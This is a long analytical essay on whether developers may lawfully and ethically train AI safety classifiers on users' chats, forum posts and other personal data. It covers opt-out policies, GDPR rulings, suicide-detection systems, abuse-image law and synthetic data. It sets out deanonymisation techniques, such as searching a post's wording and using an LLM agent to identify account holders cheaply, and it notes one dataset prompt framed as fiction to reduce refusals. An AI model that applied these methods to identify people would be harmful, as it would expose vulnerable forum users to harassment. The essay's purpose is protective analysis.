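OpenAI changed its default on 1 March 2023 and no longer trains its models on data that developers send through its API unless they opt in.

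### Does opting out of training cover safety?

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of six large American chatbot developers and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. Four appeared to include children's chats. Most let users opt out of training, but developers may still use those users' chats for some safety purposes.

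| Company | What stops after an opt-out | What continues | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training on new conversations | Monitoring for misuse, and training on chats that the user rates or has in certain restricted programmes | Whether the promise covers the classifiers that detect misuse |
| Anthropic | Training Claude on new chats | Use of flagged chats to train safety models and for safety research | How much counts as safety research |
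| Google | Use of future chats to improve its AI models | Keeping chats for 72 hours, partly to protect Google, its users and the public | Whether that protection includes updating safety classifiers |

Anthropic is the most explicit of the three. Under its privacy policy of 8 July 2026, which ConductAtlas has recorded, the company will use conversations flagged for safety review, even if the user has opted out, to detect harmful content, enforce its policies and "advance AI safety research". The company explains in *Is my data used for model training?* that this includes training models for its Safeguards team.

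This exception is older than Anthropic's general use of chats for training. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* ruled out training on users' chats except in a few cases, including when a chat was flagged for safety. In 2025 the company began training on ordinary chats too, unless users objected. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes this as a move from opt-in to opt-out and notes that the safety exception remained.

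OpenAI promises in *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026) not to train its models on new conversations once a user opts out. *Data controls in ChatGPT* gives two exceptions. OpenAI may train on a whole conversation if the user rates a response in it, and it may use sessions from its Trusted Access programmes for sensitive work to strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. Neither exception covers an ordinary chat that a classifier flags. The *Europe privacy policy* (2026) provides for monitoring content for misuse, but it does not expressly reserve a right to train classifiers on the chats of people who have opted out. The promise protects those chats if the moderation classifier is one of OpenAI's "models".

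According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), turning off the "Keep Activity" setting stops Google from using a user's future chats to improve its AI models. Google still keeps those chats for 72 hours and uses them for protection, with help from human reviewers. Its list of legal bases for Europe separately names "updating safety classifiers and model filters" as a legitimate interest. Google does not make clear whether the chats it keeps for 72 hours might be used to train a classifier.

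Without an exception like Anthropic's, a man who uses a chatbot to write threats could keep them out of the training data by changing a setting, which is the kind of veto that Fuchs objected to. But a self-harm classifier also flags people who describe harming themselves. If such a flag triggers the exception, a woman who opted out because she talks to a chatbot about her overdose loses her opt-out for those conversations. A fairer rule would override the opt-out for attempts to harm other people but respect it for disclosures of distress, a distinction that Anthropic's wording does not make.

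Eligible business customers using OpenAI's API can get stronger privacy protection than a person confiding in ChatGPT on a free account. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which software looks for misuse across a customer's related conversations and sends OpenAI only a limited signal about the type of activity. OpenAI's staff cannot read the text unless the customer shares it. A company can therefore check messages for danger without keeping them as training material, and it needs a separate reason for each.

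### People who agreed to share their chats

WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations, was collected under a much clearer agreement than any of these policies. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free use of two chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with no account needed. Before chatting, users had to accept an agreement on collecting, using and sharing the data, then confirm a second message. The conversations came from 204,736 IP addresses, so asking people first is feasible on a large scale, at least for text they have yet to write.

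The WildChat dataset is useful for safety work because at least one of two classifiers flagged 10.46% of users' messages as toxic. But one of those classifiers put 88.5% of the messages it flagged in the sexual category, so WildChat is a much better source of sexual content than of threats or self-harm.

According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), the other large collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, came from a demonstration chatbot and Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. It relied on the website's terms of use, which is closer to how platforms obtain agreement.

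Even WildChat's double consent has weaknesses. Users gave their data in exchange for access, and *Trust No Bot* (2024) warns that this may have encouraged them to bring more sensitive or forbidden tasks. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that some may have had low incomes or lived in countries where ChatGPT is banned. People with no other way to use GPT-4 were less free to refuse than those who could pay for it. *AI Fiction in the Wild* still cites users' explicit consent as part of its own justification, but reports that automated removal of names and email addresses left sensitive data behind.

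The effects of users' consent have also grown. Zhao and colleagues first released the data under a licence from their own institute, the Allen Institute for AI. By August 2024, according to *WildFeedback* (2024), it carried an open licence whose main condition is credit. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses a later version with 4.8 million conversations and treats each scrambled IP address as a user to follow people's behaviour over time. Zhao and colleagues had warned that researchers could link conversations in this way.

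### The Irish statement on private messages

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead GDPR regulator for many large technology companies because their European headquarters are there. On 4 December 2026 it published *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools*, which concerns AI agents that users connect to their email or direct messages. Several companies had planned to train models on what these agents extracted. The DPC told them that training on private communications is a serious intrusion and "is not compliant with the GDPR", and they committed not to do it.

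The DPC did not name the companies. It also got several of them to commit not to train on special category data, but talks on that and other issues are continuing. The DPC says it will check that the companies keep their commitments and will take further action where necessary.

The statement strongly indicates how the regulator would act, but it is weaker than a formal decision. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes the regulator's supervision of AI products as voluntary engagement, separate from formal inquiries. If the commitments came from that process, no company has had to argue its case in court, and the regulator has not had to give detailed legal reasons.

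The statement does not mention safety training or messages that users report. If a woman receives a threat by direct message and reports it to the platform, a literal reading of the DPC's words would bar the platform from using it to train a classifier, since the threat is a private communication. The DPC's reasons apply less well to this case. It was worried about agents with access to a whole inbox, and about people who write to the inbox's owner without knowing that an agent is reading. A report discloses one message, the recipient chooses to make it, and anyone who sends a threat should expect that the recipient might report it.

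But she reported the message so the platform would act on it, and training is a further purpose. A platform that also wants to train on the message should ask her on the reporting form, keep that request separate from the report, and take only the message she reported, not the surrounding conversation. It would have to mask the sender and anyone else named in the message, since she cannot consent for them. If the message reveals anyone's health or religion, the platform also needs an Article 9 exception. Until the DPC says more, these steps would reduce the risk of training on reported messages for a platform under its supervision, but would not remove it.

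The ban probably doesn't cover chatbot conversations. The DPC's examples are email and direct messages between people. It also reminds users of their right to opt out of AI training, which would make little sense if all training on users' data were unlawful.

### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans, a British charity that runs a helpline for people in distress, launched an app called Samaritans Radar on 29 October 2014. When a Twitter user signed up, the app searched the public tweets of everyone that user followed for phrases such as "help me" and "hate myself". If it found one, it emailed the subscriber, who could offer support, but it did not tell the person who had written the tweet. About 3,000 people subscribed within days, and the app was soon monitoring some 1.6 million accounts.

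Samaritans defended the app by pointing out that the tweets were public. Critics, including many people with mental health problems who used Twitter to support each other, replied that a stalker could subscribe as easily as a friend and would learn when the victim was most vulnerable. At first only organisations could opt out. The charity soon let individuals opt out too, but they had to know that the app existed.

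Samaritans suspended the app on 7 November, nine days after launch, and closed it permanently the following year. The UK's data protection regulator considered the app unlikely to comply with the law.

Although nobody doubted the charity's motives, the case is a good example of the breach that Nissenbaum describes. It is a weaker precedent against training a classifier, because the app existed to point out an individual to an untrained acquaintance, whereas a team can train on posts without ever acting on what one person wrote. But if a platform later runs the team's classifier on named users, the question of who receives the alert arises again.

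### Facebook's suicide detection

In 2017 Facebook began to scan posts and live videos for signs of suicidal intent, first in the United States and from November in most other countries. Trained reviewers looked at what the software found and could offer the user help or, in urgent cases, contact emergency services.

The classifier was trained on posts that users had already reported out of concern. Facebook's engineers explained in 2018 that early versions had trouble with jokes, such as someone threatening to kill himself over homework. Reported posts that reviewers had judged harmless were especially valuable because they helped the software distinguish jokes like these from serious posts. This is evidence for using real posts, and evidence that a platform's own reports can supply them without anyone scraping a support forum.

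Facebook announced the system but gave users no way to opt out. In November 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the system had helped emergency services reach about 3,500 people in a year. That figure indicates that the company used the tool a great deal, but it doesn't measure how many of those people were in danger or how many were frightened by police at the door.

Facebook left the EU out when it expanded its suicide-detection software in 2017, because data protection law there treats a guess that someone is suicidal as health data. In November 2020 it introduced a limited version in the EU for Facebook and Instagram. The software could make posts about suicide and self-harm less visible, and remove those it classified with high confidence as breaking the rules. Unlike elsewhere, it could not yet send posts to human reviewers who might get help to the person. Facebook said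 it was discussing this with regulators.

Supporters of strict privacy rules should take this outcome into account. The restrictions spared European users a form of health surveillance, but they also removed the part of the system that might bring help to a distressed person, while leaving in place the software that hides her post. Facebook published no study of whether the full system saved lives, so nobody knows how much Europeans lost. A company that wants a safety exception to privacy rules should expect to provide such evidence.

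### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line, an American charity founded in 2013, lets people in crisis exchange text messages with trained volunteers. It analysed past conversations to identify the most urgent new ones, so that volunteers could respond first to the people at highest risk. This is a strong safety purpose, since the charity used data from people who had sought help so that it could reach others in urgent need sooner.

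In 2018 the charity Crisis Text Line set up a company called Loris.ai, which sold software to make customer service conversations more empathetic. The charity gave Loris data from its conversations, with names and other identifying details removed, and held a stake in the company. For a time the same person was chief executive of both. The charity hoped the income would help pay for the helpline.

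Texters had formally agreed by continuing to text after the first automatic reply, which linked to long terms of service. Few people who are thinking about ending their lives will stop to read them, and fewer would guess that their conversation might help a company handle customer complaints.

Politico reported the arrangement on 28 January 2022. Three days later, Crisis Text Line announced it had stopped sharing data and had asked Loris to delete what it held. Loris said it had not used any of the data since early 2020. danah boyd, a technology researcher on the charity's board who had voted for the arrangement, wrote afterwards that she had been wrong.

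The project ended even though identifying details had been removed and there was no public evidence that anybody had been identified. People objected to its purpose. Their objection is hard to explain if privacy only protects people from harm, but it is what we would expect if, as Zimmer argues, privacy is also a matter of dignity.

In this case, the purpose changed from protection to commerce when the data began to benefit people unlike those it came from. Charging money was not decisive, because a company that sold the triage software to other helplines would still have been serving people in crisis. The charity also had a financial interest when it decided whether the new use was acceptable, and nobody outside the charity had the power to refuse that use.

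A safety classifier can be repurposed in the same way. The team in the running example might train a model on self-harm posts to improve a chatbot's answers, then license it to an insurer or an employer that wants to spot people likely to need sick leave. This could happen even if the posts were just as well protected as before. To rule it out, the team has to commit, before it collects anything, to limits on the uses of both the classifier and the dataset. Anthropic's exception for flagged chats would be more reassuring with a limit of this kind, since "AI safety research" at an AI company may also improve the product it sells.

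### Images that are a crime to hold

The question of consent does not arise for child sexual abuse imagery, because a child cannot consent to the abuse or to the picture. Each new viewer also adds to the harm. Most countries therefore punish possession itself, whatever the holder's purpose.

Under English law, a person charged with possessing such an image has a defence if they had a legitimate reason for having it, and the courts have accepted that genuine research could in principle be one. But downloading an image counts as "making" it, a separate offence to which that defence does not apply. The law has narrow exceptions for criminal investigations and similar work. In the United States, a person who finds fewer than three images has a defence if they promptly destroy them or report them to the police. Neither country lets a developer collect such images simply because the classifier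 would protect children.

Developers have nevertheless collected abuse images by accident. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported on LAION-5B, the collection of almost six billion image links at issue in the Hamburg copyright case. He found 3,226 entries that he suspected of leading to abuse images, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them. Without opening the pictures, Thiel selected entries that LAION's own software had scored as probably unsafe, had their addresses checked against a database of known images, and worked with the Canadian Centre for Child Protection to confirm matches. LAION took the dataset offline and in August 2024 published a new version without 2,236 links that it had matched to lists from Stanford and child protection bodies.

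NudeNet is a closer precedent than LAION-5B, which was a general dataset, because NudeNet was built to train software that detects nude images. In October 2025 the Canadian Centre reported that the dataset, which held more than 700,000 pictures gathered from the web, included more than 120 images of identified or known victims of child sexual abuse. The dataset had been available to download since 2019, and more than 250 academic works had used or cited NudeNet's data or classifier. 404 Media later reported that Google had suspended the accounts of a developer who uploaded the dataset while testing an app that finds nude pictures.

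Most of those researchers presumably did not know what they held. In England, that ignorance may be a defence to possessing abuse images, but only until they have cause to suspect. A team that searches for explicit material is also more likely to collect such images than one that avoids it. In the running example, some members of a self-harm forum will be under 18, and harassers sometimes post intimate pictures of their targets, so the simplest precaution is to download only text.

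### What the law permits instead

The main alternative is hash matching. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. Changing one pixel completely changes an ordinary hash, so tools such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA use a kind that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture. A body with permission to view the image confirms once that it is illegal and adds its hash to a list. Companies can then check uploads against the list without holding the original.

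Bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation in the UK, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection work under statutes or agreements with police and prosecutors that an individual developer lacks.

Matching finds only images that someone has already confirmed. Finding new ones requires a classifier, which makes more mistakes. *SoK* (2023), a survey of moderation in encrypted services, suggests that a company using machine learning instead of matching may need to respond less severely or be more open about its methods. Developers can avoid training their own classifier by using an existing one. OpenAI (2025) uses one from Thorn, an American child protection organisation, together with blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation. It also has to report apparent abuse material, and keeps flagged images for manual review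 even for customers whose data it otherwise does not retain. The company's specific legal duty to report is not a general permission to build a dataset.

The only sure way to find out whether an AI model can produce abuse images is to try, and in the UK a successful test would be a crime. In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise chosen AI developers and child protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models for this ability. The permission would also cover testing for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The government promised to consult experts on how to keep the material secure and protect the testers' wellbeing.

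Passing the bill would not by itself protect anyone, because ministers must first choose who may test. A developer has to confirm that the power is in force and that its authorisation covers the planned test. As proposed, the measure would permit testing models but not collecting real images to train a classifier.

Since December 2020, EU law on the confidentiality of communications has covered messaging apps and webmail, which put voluntary scanning of private messages for abuse images in legal doubt. Lawmakers passed a temporary exemption in July 2021 and later extended it to 3 April 2026. In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending it by another two years. A company that scans messages after 3 April 2026 can rely on the exemption only if a further extension is in force.

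Even under the exemption, providers could keep suspected abuse material only for listed purposes. These included reporting it to the authorities and creating a hash of it, but not training a classifier.

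## Whether people can be identified from a dataset or a model

Developers often promise to remove names before they use or publish people's posts, as Crisis Text Line did with the conversations it gave to Loris, but a post can still reveal who wrote it. Its wording can lead to the original page, and details about a job or a family can identify the writer. A model trained on the post may also store some of it. Publishing posts without names can therefore harm the people who wrote them, which is a separate objection from the appeal to dignity.

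### Searching for the wording

The simplest way to find the author of a post is to paste a sentence from it into a search engine. Reagle (2022), in *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research*, tested this on 22 research reports that used posts from Reddit. Reagle searched for phrases of more than ten words with Google, Reddit's own search and a separate index, RedditSearch, usually reading no more than the first page or 20 results. Three of the reports quoted posts word for word, and Reagle found 38 of their 41 sources (about 93%). Reagle also found sources in 11 of the 19 reports that claimed to have reworded posts, so rewording does not guarantee that a post can't be traced.

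If the rate for exact quotes held for the team's file, anyone who downloaded it could find the originals of about 9,300 of its 10,000 self-harm posts. That rate comes from only 41 quotes, so chance alone could put the figure anywhere from about 8,100 to 9,700, and the real uncertainty is larger because the quotes came from just three reports. The figure could be lower for posts from a small forum, because Google may have indexed only part of it, whereas Reddit is unusually easy to search. It could also be higher, because a dataset contains whole posts and a searcher can pick the most distinctive sentence in each.

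A better-known figure, 84%, comes from *Don't quote me* (Ayers, Caputi and colleagues, 2018), which examined 112 health papers that used Twitter. The researchers could trace at least one quoted user in 68 of the 81 papers that quoted tweets. Because the figure is a share of papers, not tweets, it is little help in estimating how many of 10,000 posts someone could trace.

A search leads to an account, which on a self-harm forum usually shows only a nickname. Reagle did not try to find out who anyone was, and knew of no user who had been harmed because of a research report. But the account page may show everything else the user has posted. Even if nobody learns their real name, they can be harassed or feel they have to abandon a nickname they have used for years. Some researchers rely on quoting from throwaway accounts, which people create for a single post. One of the reports Reagle checked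 claimed to quote only from such accounts, but some of the users it quoted were explaining why they were not using one.

Current safety datasets have the same weakness. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that people could still be identified from public posts, and they used software to replace names in the posts they collected and then look for leftover identifiers. But a sentence with no name in it passes such a check, and because the forum posts kept their original wording, a sentence from them is still easy to search for.

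### From an account to a person

Until recently, a skilled investigator needed hours to identify the person behind a nickname, so few people were worth the effort. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) shows that language models can now do much of this work cheaply.

The researchers began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they knew because the users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts, and the researchers removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from the summary. They then gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people, named the wrong person 25 times and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

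Recall is the share of people the system correctly identifies, here 67%. Precision is the share of its answers that are right, here 90%. An attacker can usually raise precision by accepting only the most confident answers, but this lowers recall.

For larger tests, Lermen and colleagues built a system in which one model extracts details from a person's posts, such as their job, interests and writing style. Software then finds the accounts with the most similar details, and a stronger model compares the best candidates and gives a confidence level. The system relies more on what people write about than on how they write.

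| Task | Possible matches | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a known person's Hacker News account from their LinkedIn profile | About 89,000 | 45.1% | 99% |
| Match a Reddit user's posts from before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | About a third | 99% |
| Match a Reddit user's posts in a general film forum to their posts in specialist ones | 9,781 | 2.8% | 99% |

An older method, designed for matching film ratings, scored 0.1% on the LinkedIn task. The figure for film forums was low because the system could use only opinions about films, and nearly half of the users had mentioned just one film in both places. Identification depends heavily on what people reveal. At 90% precision, the system found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

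These experiments probably overstate the danger to a careful person. Someone who links to a LinkedIn profile is not trying to hide, and may mention employers and projects that a member of a self-harm forum would leave out. The system also had whole posting histories, while a safety dataset may contain only one post by each person. A team that replaces each username with a code that stays the same across posts partly rebuilds those histories.

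Even if a dataset has only one post per person, an attacker can search for the post's wording, find the account and give its history to an agent. At the prices Lermen and colleagues paid, doing this for 9,300 accounts would cost between $9,300 and $37,200. We can't tell from these experiments how many members the agent would identify. Taking 67% of the 9,300 accounts would give about 6,200, but this assumes forum members are as open about themselves as the Hacker News users.

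At a precision of 90%, one in ten of the people named is the wrong person, and someone falsely linked to an account about self-harm could lose a job as easily as the account's real owner.

### Getting text back out of a model

If the team releases only a model and keeps the posts private, nobody else can search them. The remaining worry is memorisation, in which a model stores training text closely enough that someone can extract it.

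Training a language model adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make each next word of the training text more probable. The model usually learns general patterns this way, but one exact continuation can become so probable that the model reproduces a whole passage. An attacker who knows how a post begins can type the opening and see whether the model completes it. An attacker who doesn't know any of the text can have the model generate a large amount of it, pick out the passages that are unusually probable under the model, and check whether they appear on the web.

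A model is more likely to memorise a passage that is repeated in its training data, because each copy pushes the parameters in the same direction. A post that other members quoted in full, or that appears in several archives, is therefore at greater risk than one that appears once. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, can have a similar effect because developers often run through the data several times. The risk also depends on what the model learns to predict. When developers pair desperate messages with good answers, they often train the model to produce only the answer, which makes it less likely to memorise the message. The second *DExperts* model was trained to write toxic comments, so it is more likely to memorise the comments in its training data.

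A classifier that returns only a label or a score cannot reproduce a post, but someone who already has the post can sometimes work out whether it was in the training data, because models tend to make more confident predictions about examples they were trained on. This reveals little about the woman on the forum, since the post itself reveals far more. But if the training data came from the patients of one clinic, it would show that she had been a patient there.

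A classifier's parameters may contain personal data even if it normally returns only a label. A guard model such as Llama Guard is a language model, so someone who downloads it can try to make it write more than a label. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) tells regulators to consider direct access to a model as well as its answers to ordinary queries.

### A detector that learns who is writing

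A hate speech detector might also learn to recognise frequent offenders by their style, and label a post partly by who wrote it. In *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off*, Meisenbacher, Garbuz and colleagues (August 2026) tested whether this happens in BERT, a widely used language model from Google. They fine-tuned it to detect hate on older collections of Reddit comments and tweets. They then took the detector's internal representation of each text, the list of numbers it uses to choose a label, and trained a second, simple model to guess the author from those numbers.

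The researchers repeated the test on texts cleaned with different methods. Presidio, a Microsoft tool, replaces names and other identifiers. The researchers' own method, AGNOSPEECH, removes identifiers, keeps only the 60% of words that matter most for detecting hate, then puts some of the deleted words back at random so that people can still read the text. The table gives the results for the more thorough version of AGNOSPEECH.

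| | 25 Reddit users | 50 Reddit users | 10 Twitter users |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Author guessed correctly** | | | |
| Always naming the most frequent author | 8.2% | 4.5% | 53.1% |
| BERT before training on hate speech | 40.7% | 25.4% | 84.0% |
| Hate detector, original text | 39.8% | 21.7% | 88.2% |
| Hate detector, names replaced by Presidio | 39.0% | 19.2% | 83.5% |
| Hate detector, text cleaned by AGNOSPEECH | 22.7% | 14.8% | 75.1% |
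| **Hate detected correctly** | | | |
| Original text | 89.0% | 86.0% | 91.0% |
| Text cleaned by AGNOSPEECH | 89.3% | 86.8% | 85.6% |

Meisenbacher and colleagues conclude that detectors may achieve their accuracy partly by encoding who is writing, but the evidence for that is thin. Training BERT to detect hate made authors slightly harder to recognise in the Reddit data. It made them easier to recognise only in the Twitter data, where three people wrote almost all the tweets. The detectors also wrongly flagged some authors' harmless posts more often than others'. This is a reason for concern about fairness, but each author contributed few test posts.

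The results are more useful as a test of removing names, which lowered the share of correct guesses by less than one percentage point for the 25 Reddit users. Most of the identifying information was in the rest of the text, and BERT could detect it even before it was trained on hate speech. AGNOSPEECH hid authorship considerably better, without reducing hate speech detection on Reddit but lowering it by about five points on Twitter.

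In a separate test, a model trained to name authors directly from the original text did very badly on cleaned text. For the 25 Reddit users, it was right 4.8% of the time after Presidio had replaced names, while always naming the most frequent author would have scored 16%. The model was probably unprepared for altered text, and an attacker could retrain it, so the low score doesn't show that cleaning protects authors.

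These experiments involved only a few dozen known authors with many posts each. Choosing among 25 people is far easier than finding one stranger among millions, and the main attack requires access to the detector's internals. These limits make it impractical for identifying someone who posted once on a forum.

### When the law treats data as anonymous

Anonymous data falls outside the GDPR. If the team could make its posts anonymous, it would need a legal basis for collecting and anonymising them but not for publishing the result.

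The Court of Justice addressed the question on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank to comment on a decision about compensation. It replaced the names on some of the comments and passed them to the consultancy Deloitte without telling the people who wrote them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, objected.

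In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a personal opinion is necessarily closely linked to the person who holds it, so comments collected by the Single Resolution Board (SRB) related to the people who wrote them. But pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone who holds it. It may be personal for the SRB, which can restore the names, but not for a recipient that has no realistic way to do so. The SRB still had to tell the commenters who would receive their comments, because that duty depended on whether the SRB could identify them when it collected the comments.

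This ruling may not allow the team to send masked posts to another university as anonymous data. The forum posts are on the open web, so the other university might be able to search for a post's text and find out who wrote it. Deloitte could not have done this with the shareholders' comments, which had been sent to a public body.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) apply the ruling in more detail. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz. Under the draft, data is anonymous if the likelihood of identifying anyone in it by means that people are reasonably likely to use is insignificant, even if it is not zero. Those means include a web search. A person can be identified without being named if they can be distinguished from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, so finding a woman's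 forum account may be enough.

To test whether a dataset is anonymous, the EDPB asks whether any record is a unique combination of details, whether anyone could link a record to other data about the same person, and whether anyone could infer something specific about an individual. Data is anonymous if it passes all three checks, but if it fails any, it needs closer analysis. A post of several paragraphs will almost always be unique, and a search links it to an account. The team's file would therefore fail the first two checks, and closer analysis is unlikely to show that posts still online are anonymous.

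Some common arguments for treating the posts as anonymous would not help much. The EDPB would treat the whole file as personal data if even a few of the people in it were identifiable, unless the team handled those people's posts separately. It warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to identify anyone. It also says that a contract is not equivalent to a legal ban, so users' promise in a download agreement not to identify anyone can support technical protection but cannot replace it. The team also could not send the posts to a labelling company and call them anonymous there, because a company working on the team's behalf is judged by the team's ability to identify people.

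### When a model is anonymous

A model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, even if its developers never meant it to reveal anything about the people in the data. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB says that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters. The model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract a person's data from it directly or obtain that data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident.

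Developers have to document why they think their model meets this standard. A regulator may expect tougher testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only employees can use. Passing a test shows only that the model resists the particular attack used in that test.

The EDPB's 2026 draft adds a helpful way to test whether an inference about a person depends on that person's own data. Suppose the classifier flags the phrase "sewer slide" as a reference to suicide, and someone uses this to infer that a particular woman was suicidal when she wrote it. The team could train a second version without her posts. If that version supports the same inference, the inference comes from how people in general use the phrase. If only the original version supports it, the original has retained information about her. Developers who say they are interested in words and not in individuals could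 use this test to support their claim, although repeating it for thousands of authors would be expensive.

A classifier that returns only a score has a good chance of counting as anonymous, while a text generator fine-tuned on the posts has a worse one. In the EDPB's view, the GDPR does not apply to running an anonymous model, even one that was trained unlawfully, as long as running it involves no personal data. Regulators could still act over the training.

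### Recognising the target

Masking also has to protect the woman a harasser attacks, and it may protect her less than it protects him. Suppose the team replaces her name with a marker, but the post still says that she teaches chemistry at a village school and lost a court case in March. Her pupils, neighbours and former husband would recognise her at once, even though a stranger may not.

If an abusive post is still online, anyone who finds it by searching for its wording will see the name that the dataset replaced with a marker. The search may fail if the platform has removed the post, but people who know the person named could recognise her from the dataset's text without searching.

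The EDPB's draft lists partners, friends, colleagues and neighbours among those who may be able to identify someone, because they have information that others lack. In one of its examples, a research institute can disregard such people because it keeps its data secure and a leak is very unlikely to reach them. A team that publishes its dataset openly cannot make that argument. The draft also cites *OC v Commission*, in which the Court of Justice held that whether someone is identifiable from a press release depends on what investigative journalists could work out from it, since it is written for them. By the same reasoning, whether the target of an abusive post is identifiable from a dataset that anyone may download depends on what the target's acquaintances could work out.

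### Which risks have been measured

The evidence is strongest for the risk from publishing exact wording. Reagle measured how often a search finds a quoted Reddit post, and the only inference is that the result applies to other forums. Lermen and colleagues measured how often a language model can identify the person behind an account, but they studied people who were not hiding their identity, so the rate for members of a self-harm forum is a guess.

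The risk of identification from a classifier whose training posts stay private is mostly inferred. According to the EDPB, researchers have shown that training text can be extracted from some models, but this does not show how often a model that returns only a label would expose a post. Meisenbacher and colleagues measured whether an author can be identified from such a model's internal numbers, not how often the model exposes posts. The risk to targets is also inferred, because these experiments tried to identify the people who wrote the posts, not the people the posts attacked.

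Before it publishes anything, the team can test how easily posts from its own forum can be found by searching. Two people could search for a random sample of 100 posts in about a day. If they found even a handful, the team could no longer call the file anonymous.

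## Whether invented, commissioned or donated text can replace real posts

People who want to replace real posts argue that if a team could build an equally good classifier from text that nobody posted in anger or distress, it would have no good reason to take real posts without asking. Under the proportionality test and the EDPB's advice to consider synthetic data first, the team would also have to use the substitute. The ethical and legal questions therefore both depend on how much real posts improve the classifier.

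However, a classifier trained on invented text could be "equally good" on average and still miss the few messages that matter most, such as a teenager's joke about her "barcode".

### How the alternatives are made

The cheapest substitute is text written by a language model. For *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o read long hateful posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum, and describe the kind of person who might have written each one. They added ordinary character descriptions from a public collection and chose 2,285 that differed widely. Eight language models then wrote short monologues in which each character gave a favourable or unfavourable view of 34 groups. The prompt presented this as work on a novel, partly to reduce refusals, but Claude 3 Haiku still produced usable text for only 12.3% of prompts, against 99.2% for Llama 3.1. A monologue counted as hateful if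 at least four of six AI judges agreed. Generating 791,283 texts took about $120 in fees and 40 hours on a graphics processor, excluding labelling.

Templates give developers more control. For HateCheck, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) wrote sentences such as "I hate [group]" and filled in the names of several groups. They paired hateful sentences with harmless ones that look similar, including sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it. HateCheck contains 3,728 short cases in 29 tests, each aimed at one possible weakness. These cases help developers find out why a classifier fails, but a classifier that passes them all may still fail on messier text.

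Developers can also pay people to write. For *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) recruited native speakers, who spent six weeks writing harmful prompts and harmless counterparts in standard Arabic and five dialects. The writers knew what the text was for and agreed to its use. They produced 24,051 prompts, including 3,890 about self-harm. The writers for *BullyBench* (Verma, Balaaji and colleagues, 2025) were 15- and 16-year-olds, who helped create a test set of bullying conversations based on young people's experience.

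Donation is the only alternative that supplies real posts. People have donated ordinary posts from X to the Community Archive, and some people will donate more painful ones. In 2021, organisers of a competition on predicting suicide risk gave research teams access to tweets that people had donated for research, including some by users who had attempted suicide. The American project OurDataHelps has also let relatives donate the posts of someone who died by suicide.

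A family's permission should count, and the family may own the copyright as heirs, but their permission is not the same as the writer's. She may have kept the account secret from them, and some of her posts may be about them.

### Detecting hate with invented examples

Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained a small language model, DeBERTa-v3, only on a balanced selection of 67,452 of their synthetic texts. They report an average F1 score of 77.5 on four test sets. F1 combines the share of hateful posts that a detector finds with the share of posts it flags that are hateful, and a perfect score is 100. But one of the four test sets is also machine-written, and the detector scored highest on it, at 88.9. The table covers the three sets written by people, with averages recalculated from the published scores.

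| Detector | Training text | HateXplain | Davidson (tweets) | Measuring Hate Speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 13 existing hate speech datasets | 71.7 | 90.8 | 68.8 | 77.1 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa, trained further | The same, then PersonaHate | 74.1 | 84.6 | 70.1 | 76.3 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | Text written to fool a detector | 72.4 | 82.3 | 66.7 | 73.8 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | PersonaHate only | 71.3 | 78.8 | 70.9 | 73.7 |
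| RoBERTa | PersonaHate only | 66.7 | 74.7 | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| Detoxify-BERT | Jigsaw's comments | 63.5 | 73.6 | 71.8 | 69.6 |

DeBERTa-v3 trails the best detector by 3.4 points, almost entirely because it scores lower on the Davidson tweets. On the other two sets, it roughly equals or beats a detector built from 13 existing datasets. It also outperforms the detector trained on Jigsaw's comments, though that detector was trained to detect toxicity in general rather than hate speech.

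The comparison is rough because the detectors differ in more than their training text. RoBERTa, which is closer in design to the Cardiff detector, scored only 70.4 when trained on invented text. But some of the 13 datasets may overlap with the test sets, which would inflate the Cardiff detector's score. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also removed posts from the tests that were offensive but not hateful, and such posts are often the hardest to judge.

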